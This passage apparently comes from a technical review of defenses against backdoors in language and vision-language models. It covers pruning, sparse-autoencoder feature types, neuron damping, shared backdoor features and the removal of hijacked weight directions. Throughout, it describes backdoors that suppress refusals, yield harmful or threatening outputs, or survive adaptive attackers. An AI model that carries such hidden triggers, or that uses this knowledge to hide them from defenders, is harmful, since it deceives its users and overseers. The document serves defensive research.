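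Some overlap between trigger heads and language heads is close to inevitable, because both experiments look for heads that make text in the target language more probable. Any head that helps to select French words can score well in both, regardless of what activates it. Filter deletion in image networks has a similar problem, since any neuron that supports the attacker's class tends to look shared.

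Backdoors with other outputs may reuse less of what the model has already learned. For example, Souly, Rando and colleagues' backdoor makes a model produce gibberish, which does not require the grammar of any language. A model trained with both kinds of trigger would allow a direct comparison. If the gibberish trigger shared far fewer heads with ordinary language than the French trigger did, most of the overlap in Gaperon would come from the choice of output. *LLM Forensics* argues that more dangerous backdoors may resemble the language switch, because they could redirect abilities the model already has but safety training normally suppresses.

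## Pruning and feature-level tests on other language and vision-language models

The French trigger in Gaperon used some of the same attention heads as ordinary French, but part of its signal followed a direction that language probes did not detect. Two signals can share components and still be distinct, because a network does not have to give each feature its own neuron.

### Two features on the same neurons

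A layer's activations form a vector with one entry per neuron, and a feature can be any direction in that space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small ReLU networks can represent more features than they have dimensions, a phenomenon it calls superposition. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that when features outnumber neurons, they can't each have their own neuron, so neurons have to respond to several features. Sharing neurons this way works as long as few features are active at once.

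The cost is interference. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives an example with five features in two dimensions, whose directions form a regular pentagon with neighbors 72° apart. If two neighboring features are both active at strength 1, a later layer that reads off one of them gets

1 + cos 72° ≈ 1.31

instead of 1.

A trigger and a clean feature can share neurons in the same way. Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations a and b, and later layers read a clean feature from (a + b)/2 and the trigger from (a − b)/2. The table gives the activations and the two readings.

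| Intervention | Clean input | Clean, trigger readings | Triggered input | Clean, trigger readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 2) | 2, 0 | (3, 1) | 2, 1 |
| Delete a | (0, 2) | 1, −1 | (0, 1) | 0.5, −0.5 |
| Delete b | (2, 0) | 1, 1 | (3, 0) | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Remove the direction (1, −1) | (2, 2) | 2, 0 | (2, 2) | 2, 0 |

Both neurons fire on clean inputs, and the trigger changes both activations. Deleting either neuron halves the clean feature on clean inputs, and deleting b also makes clean inputs look as if they contain the trigger. Neither neuron can therefore be pruned without damage, but removing the trigger's direction eliminates the trigger reading and leaves clean inputs unchanged.

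Removing one direction here does not weaken the other feature's reading because the two directions are perpendicular. In the pentagon, removing one feature's direction leaves the readings of its two neighbors at 90% of their original strength and those of the other two features at 35%. With thousands of dimensions, directions can be much closer to perpendicular, so the loss can be much smaller.

Sparse autoencoders, which *LLM Forensics* used on Gaperon, are meant to recover such directions from recorded activations. An encoder computes a strength for each feature and sets most of these strengths to zero, and training favors accurate reconstructions that use few features. For the two-neuron layer, a successful autoencoder would list (1, 1) and (1, −1) separately if its training data contained enough triggered inputs. In a real network, an autoencoder can miss a feature or split it into several,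 so the directions are only estimates.

### Pruning without looking for the backdoor

*ToxScreen* tested a weaker form of the localization claim in fine-tuned language models. If general ability is spread widely through a model and a backdoor is not, pruning should damage the backdoor first, even if the defender doesn't try to find it.

The study compared five kinds of pruning: removing attention heads, removing MLP layers, zeroing the smallest weights in the whole model, zeroing the smallest weights in each layer, and zeroing weights at random. It tested each at 0%, 10%, 50% and 90% sparsity. One type of backdoor made models answer harmful requests that they would otherwise refuse, and another made their answers strongly negative. The study measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The table gives approximate results at 50% sparsity.

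| Backdoor | What the study pruned | Attack success before | Attack success after | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal suppression | Attention heads | 21% | 10% | 0.43–0.45 |
| Refusal suppression | MLP layers | 21% | 7% | 0.43–0.45 |
| Refusal suppression | Weights across the model | 21% | 2% | 0.30 |
| Negative sentiment | Attention heads or MLP layers | 46% | 26% | 0.44 |

After structured pruning, which removes whole heads or layers, the refusal-suppression models kept about three quarters of their MMLU score but at most half of their attack success. *ToxScreen* concludes that this backdoor is more localized than general ability. The sentiment models' MMLU score fell from 0.58 to 0.44 and their attack success also dropped, so the paper describes that backdoor as at least as distributed as general ability.

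The contrast depends on subtracting the score that guessing earns on MMLU, about 0.25. After this adjustment, the sentiment models kept 58% of their MMLU score, almost the same as the 57% of attack success they kept, and the refusal-suppression backdoors still look more fragile, at 48% or 33%. Without the adjustment, the sentiment models kept 76% of their MMLU score, which would make their backdoor look fragile too.

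At 90% sparsity, attack success for the sentiment backdoor rose to between 61% and 81%, while MMLU fell to chance. *ToxScreen* interprets this as the backdoor persisting and sometimes growing stronger. But the judge, a language model, may label text from such a damaged model negative with or without the trigger, and the pruning results do not include untriggered prompts. In the refusal tests, damage could instead lower attack success even if the backdoor were intact, because the model may no longer be able to write a competent answer to a harmful request.

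None of the five methods prunes individual neurons or ranks them by their activity on clean inputs, so the experiment provides little evidence about dormancy. It also measures redundancy as much as localization. If a backdoor needed three particular heads and the defender removed half of all heads at random, the backdoor would survive only about one time in eight, but one with many spare copies of those heads would usually survive.

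### Four types of sparse feature

In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to investigate why defenses that stop one kind of backdoor fail on another. They fine-tuned three language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on three datasets, with three triggers: a rare token, a phrase and a writing style. They planted two backdoors for each combination, one with mislabeled examples and one with correctly labeled examples, for a total of 54.

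On Llama-3.1-8B, a defense called BEEAR reduced average attack success to 17% for mislabeled poisoning but left it at about 90% for clean-label poisoning. RepGuard showed the opposite pattern, with attack success of 92% for mislabeled poisoning and 31% for clean-label poisoning.

To find out what differed inside the models, Zeng and colleagues compared a clean model and a poisoned one, each with and without the trigger. They measured the margin g, the attacker's target logit minus the correct label's logit, in all four conditions. Adding the trigger to the clean model, or poisoning the model without using the trigger, each changes the margin by some amount. What remains is the interaction:

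I = (g_poisoned,trigger − g_poisoned,clean) − (g_clean,trigger − g_clean,clean),

where the first word in each subscript names the model and the second the input. In three mislabeled attacks on Gemma-2-9B, the interaction made up at least 87% of the total shift. That is close to the definition of a working backdoor, which needs both the trigger and the poisoned weights.

Next, they selected the sparse features whose contributions to the margin changed most, about 60 per backdoor, and sorted them by average activation in the four conditions:

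- An interaction feature is more than twice as active in the poisoned model with the trigger as in any other condition.
- A suppressed feature is active in the other three conditions but almost silent in the poisoned model with the trigger.
- A weight-modified feature is more than twice as active in the poisoned model as in the clean one, with or without the trigger.
- A mixed feature is any that fits none of these descriptions.

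The tests for the first three types also add a small margin, so a tiny difference is not enough for a nearly inactive feature to qualify. The table gives one example of each type from Gemma, then the shares across all models and datasets.

| Type | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger | Share, mislabeled | Share, clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
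| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 47.0% | 20.8% |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 25.5% | 20.9% |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | 19.3% | 45.9% |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 8.3% | 12.3% |

Interaction features were the most common type in all 27 mislabeled cases, and mixed features were the most common in all 27 clean-label cases. Both sets used the same models and triggers, which allows a comparison between true and false labels that the study of spiking networks lacked. The result supports the idea that clean-label backdoors rely less on features that respond only to the trigger.

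### Whether "mixed" means shared

Zeng and colleagues describe mixed features as entangling benign and backdoor computation. The example in the table fits that description, because the feature is strongly active on clean inputs and the trigger nearly doubles its activation. But the mixed category holds every feature that fits no other category, so it can also include features with no role in the clean task. A feature with activations of 0, 10, 0 and 10 in the four conditions responds only to the trigger's text, in both models, yet it counts as mixed under the rule. The 45.9% is therefore not the share of backdoor features that clean computation also uses.

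The other categories can contain shared features too. Suppressed features are active on clean inputs by definition, and many probably help the network recognize the correct class. Even an interaction feature may be shared, because the averages appear to cover only inputs from the class that the attacker wants misclassified. In the original three-neuron network, a trigger that raises h2 from 1 to 4 on class A inputs produces the values 1, 1, 1 and 4. The rule labels h2 an interaction feature, even though the network cannot recognize class B without h2.

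The researchers did not remove the features of one type and measure both attack success and clean accuracy, which would have tested for sharing directly. Their features are also directions in the residual stream, so even a feature used only by the backdoor could involve neurons that the clean task needs.

The exact percentages are doubtful as well. Zeng and colleagues found more interaction features under mislabeled poisoning and more mixed features under clean-label poisoning at every threshold setting they tried. But on Llama, raising the minimum margin from 0 to 1 at the lowest ratio increased the interaction share under mislabeled poisoning from 38% to 94%. A larger margin makes the interaction test harder to pass, so the share should not rise for the same set of features. The published rule cannot have produced both figures, so the direction of the contrast is a safer finding than the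 percentages.

Zeng and colleagues also tested a repair that resets suspicious features to their values in a reference model. With a clean fine-tuned model as the reference, attack success fell to 15.4% or less in every case. With only the public pretrained model, it fell to 28.2% or less, and clean accuracy dropped by at most 3.4 points.

This repair isolates features and shows that they matter to the backdoor. It does not test the explanation based on feature types, because it selects features by how unusual their activations are, regardless of type. The reported attack success rates are also the lowest found with little loss of clean accuracy, and a defender without the trigger could not choose settings that way. The study did not compare the repair with fine-pruning.

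### Damping critical neurons

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents a defense that works directly on neurons. It targets backdoors that make language models comply with harmful requests. The defender first searches for short strings that have the same effect as the unknown trigger, then compares average activations on harmful prompts that contain these strings with those on ordinary and harmful prompts that don't.

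A neuron counts as critical if its activation is positive in both cases and rises by a set amount and by at least 25% to 50%, depending on the model. In some parts of the network, a neuron also counts if its activation changes sign. The defender then multiplies the critical neurons' weights by a small damping factor. This affects 0.1% of neurons on average, but Li and colleagues also count entries of the vector that an MLP adds to the residual stream as neurons.

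Across five models and four attacks, damping reduced average attack success with the original triggers from 65% to 2.5%, while the models kept an average of about 97% of their normal performance. This supports localization, as did the small numbers of neurons deleted in image networks. The best of several other pruning methods left average attack success at 30%, but the comparison did not include fine-pruning. Fine-tuning on safety data did about as well as damping on three of the five models, reducing attack success to between 1% and 3%.

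The selection rule can pick a neuron that already fires strongly on ordinary prompts, as long as the trigger makes it fire somewhat more strongly. Liu and colleagues suggested this kind of coding by strength in 2018. The paper doesn't report how active the selected neurons were on ordinary prompts, so some may have been nearly silent.

The experiments with the damping factor give a better hint of sharing. When the factor was very close to zero, scores for coding, conversation and instruction following collapsed. At 0.1, attack success was still low and ability was almost unchanged. (The paper calls 0.1 its default, though its table of settings lists 0.01.) If these neurons served only the backdoor, deleting them should have done little harm. Normal ability seems to depend on at least some of their output, while the backdoor seems to require a stronger response from them. However, deleting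 an equally small set of other highly active neurons might also damage the model, and the paper doesn't test this.

Li and colleagues also compared whole representations in a backdoored Llama-2-7B. In the early layers, the representations of harmful prompts with the trigger were close to those of harmful prompts without it, but by the last layer examined they were more similar to those of harmless requests. The trigger may therefore make the model process a harmful request as an ordinary one, in which case the answer would come largely from the same parts of the network that answer ordinary questions.

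### Features common to several backdoors

If different backdoors depended on the same few features, a defender could suppress those features without knowing the trigger. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues looked for such features in Qwen3-8B (*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, 2026). "Shared" in their title means common to several backdoors, not to a backdoor and clean computation.

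One study ran the same triggered prompts through the original model and a backdoored copy, then listed the ten sparse features whose average activation changed most. It did this for three backdoors: one that produces harmful answers, one that locks the model behind a password and one that makes it print a fixed threatening phrase. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists. Lists drawn at random from the dictionary of about 65,000 features would almost never overlap this much. But the original model had not been fine-tuned on these tasks, so the five features might partly reflect fine-tuning in general. Comparing the backdoored models with a copy fine-tuned on clean data would have tested this.

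Mahmoud and colleagues then tried to control other backdoors by subtracting a feature's direction from the residual stream on triggered prompts or adding it on clean ones. Subtracting one feature reduced attack success by 96% for a sentiment backdoor and by 79% for a backdoor that gives unsafe advice when a certain country is mentioned. Adding a different feature produced these behaviors on 89% and 78% of clean prompts, respectively.

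No single feature suppressed every backdoor. One feature completely suppressed a backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests but had no effect on the sentiment backdoor. When the attacker edited the model's weights directly instead of fine-tuning it, the best feature reduced attack success by only 42%.

These features probably also fire on some clean inputs. Mahmoud and colleagues used AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, to measure how well individual features distinguish triggered prompts from clean ones. The best single feature averaged between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on the model. A feature that fired on every triggered prompt and no clean one would score 1, and some features in the Gaperon models came close. Mahmoud and colleagues interpret the five features as a switch between modes of behavior, not as trigger detectors.

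The five common features could not control an inductive backdoor, in which the model learns a broad association and applies it to unrelated questions. In this case, dates in 2027 led the model to favor answers connected with Israel. Two other features could control this behavior, and both were specialized to Hebrew text and content about Israel. The backdoor thus seems to reuse features that represent an ordinary subject, and removing them would presumably make the model worse at that subject.

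The paper's defense blocks the five features, or their equivalents in other models, during fine-tuning so that training cannot use them to build a backdoor. On Qwen3-8B, the backdoor that produces harmful answers succeeded 3% of the time with this defense and 95% without it. Refusal backdoors were harder to prevent, probably because ordinary safety behavior uses some of the same mechanisms. The defender has to control the fine-tuning, and the method does not repair a model that already has a backdoor. The paper does not compare it with fine-pruning.

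The method appears to do little harm to the models' general performance, but the evidence for that is limited. On the two Gemma models and Llama, MMLU scores averaged between 0.7 and 2 points higher with the method than without it. The two larger Qwen models scored around 25% with or without the method, which is chance, so the test could not have detected any damage. The paper gives no MMLU result for Qwen3-8B, the model in which the researchers found the five features.

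### Removing hijacked directions

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, work with directions in the weights of models that answer questions about images or write captions. In the main experiments, the attacker fine-tunes only the adapter, a small network that converts image features into input for the language model.

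Fine-tuning changes a layer's pretrained weights W by ΔW, so the layer computes (W + ΔW)x for an input x. A singular value decomposition of ΔW gives the input directions it responds to most strongly. Yang and colleagues compared these leading directions in a backdoored update with those in a benign one. Most were within 30° of the benign directions, but a few were more than 70° away. Yang and colleagues call those few "hijacked" because the backdoor seems to have diverted them from the normal task.

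A defender has no benign update for comparison but can approximate one by training the public pretrained weights for a few steps on clean examples. The defender then collects the directions more than 50° away in a matrix D and changes the layer's output to

Wx + ΔW(x − DDᵀx).

This removes the update's response to the hijacked directions but keeps the pretrained weights' response to them. Any features the original network computed from those directions therefore remain available, which may be one reason the method does little harm.

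Of these four groups, only Yang and colleagues tested fine-pruning, in a version modified for the adapter. The table gives attack success in percent, then clean performance, both averaged over six attacks. Clean performance is either CIDEr, a caption-quality score that can exceed 100, or question-answering accuracy.

| Model and task | No defense | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Hijacked directions removed |
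|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, captions | 96.0 / 120.8 | 82.6 / 132.2 | 26.9 / 125.5 | 0 / 126.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5, questions | 97.5 / 72.2 | 95.6 / 67.4 | 47.2 / 67.0 | 0 / 71.3 |
| Qwen3-VL, captions | 99.1 / 62.8 | 51.2 / 63.4 | 43.7 / 62.6 | 0 / 62.6 |
| Qwen3-VL, questions | 99.0 / 84.1 | 16.9 / 48.5 | 51.9 / 85.8 | 0 / 83.5 |

Removing hijacked directions stopped all 24 attacks, and average clean performance either improved or stayed within a point of the undefended model's. The worst case was an attack on LLaVA's question answering, where accuracy fell from 70.2% to 61.4%. Fine-pruning also stopped that attack and kept accuracy slightly higher, at 64.3%.

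Some of the fine-pruning results unexpectedly support the dormant-neuron premise. In LLaVA, a BadNets backdoor succeeded on captions 98% of the time after fine-tuning alone, but only 0.6% when the defender pruned inactive neurons first. Both defenses used the same 1,000 clean examples and the same training settings, so the pruning made the difference. The defender could prune up to 95% of neurons if performance held, so some removed neurons may have been active. In Qwen3-VL, however, the same attack on captions succeeded 59% of the time after fine-tuning and 97% after fine-pruning.

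A control experiment on LLaVA's captions shows that the choice of direction matters. The defender examined the ten leading directions and removed three to seven of them, depending on the attack. Removing the same number at random left average attack success between 37% and 71%. Removing the directions most similar to the benign ones lowered caption quality. It completely stopped two of the six backdoors, WaNet and ISSBA (which makes a separate trigger for each image), but the other four still worked to some degree. WaNet and ISSBA evidently depend on directions that the clean task also uses.

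Attack success was similarly low when only the hijacked directions of the update were kept, so these directions are necessary for the backdoor but not enough on their own. A backdoor can therefore depend on shared directions and still be removed with little harm to the clean task, because the defender only has to break the part that the clean task does not need.

Yang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the defense, as Liu and colleagues did with pruning in 2018. The attacker added a penalty that pushes the update toward the benign directions. With a weak penalty, the BadNets backdoor still worked, but the defender could remove it by lowering the angle threshold from 50° to 20°. With a stronger penalty, the attack succeeded at most 5.5% of the time, even without a defense. In this test, which covered only one attack on one model, the attacker could not hide the backdoor entirely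 within the benign directions.

The method requires trusted pretrained weights, because it removes directions only from the change that fine-tuning made. It could not repair a model such as Gaperon, whose backdoors came from pre-training, unless the defender had a copy from before the poisoning.
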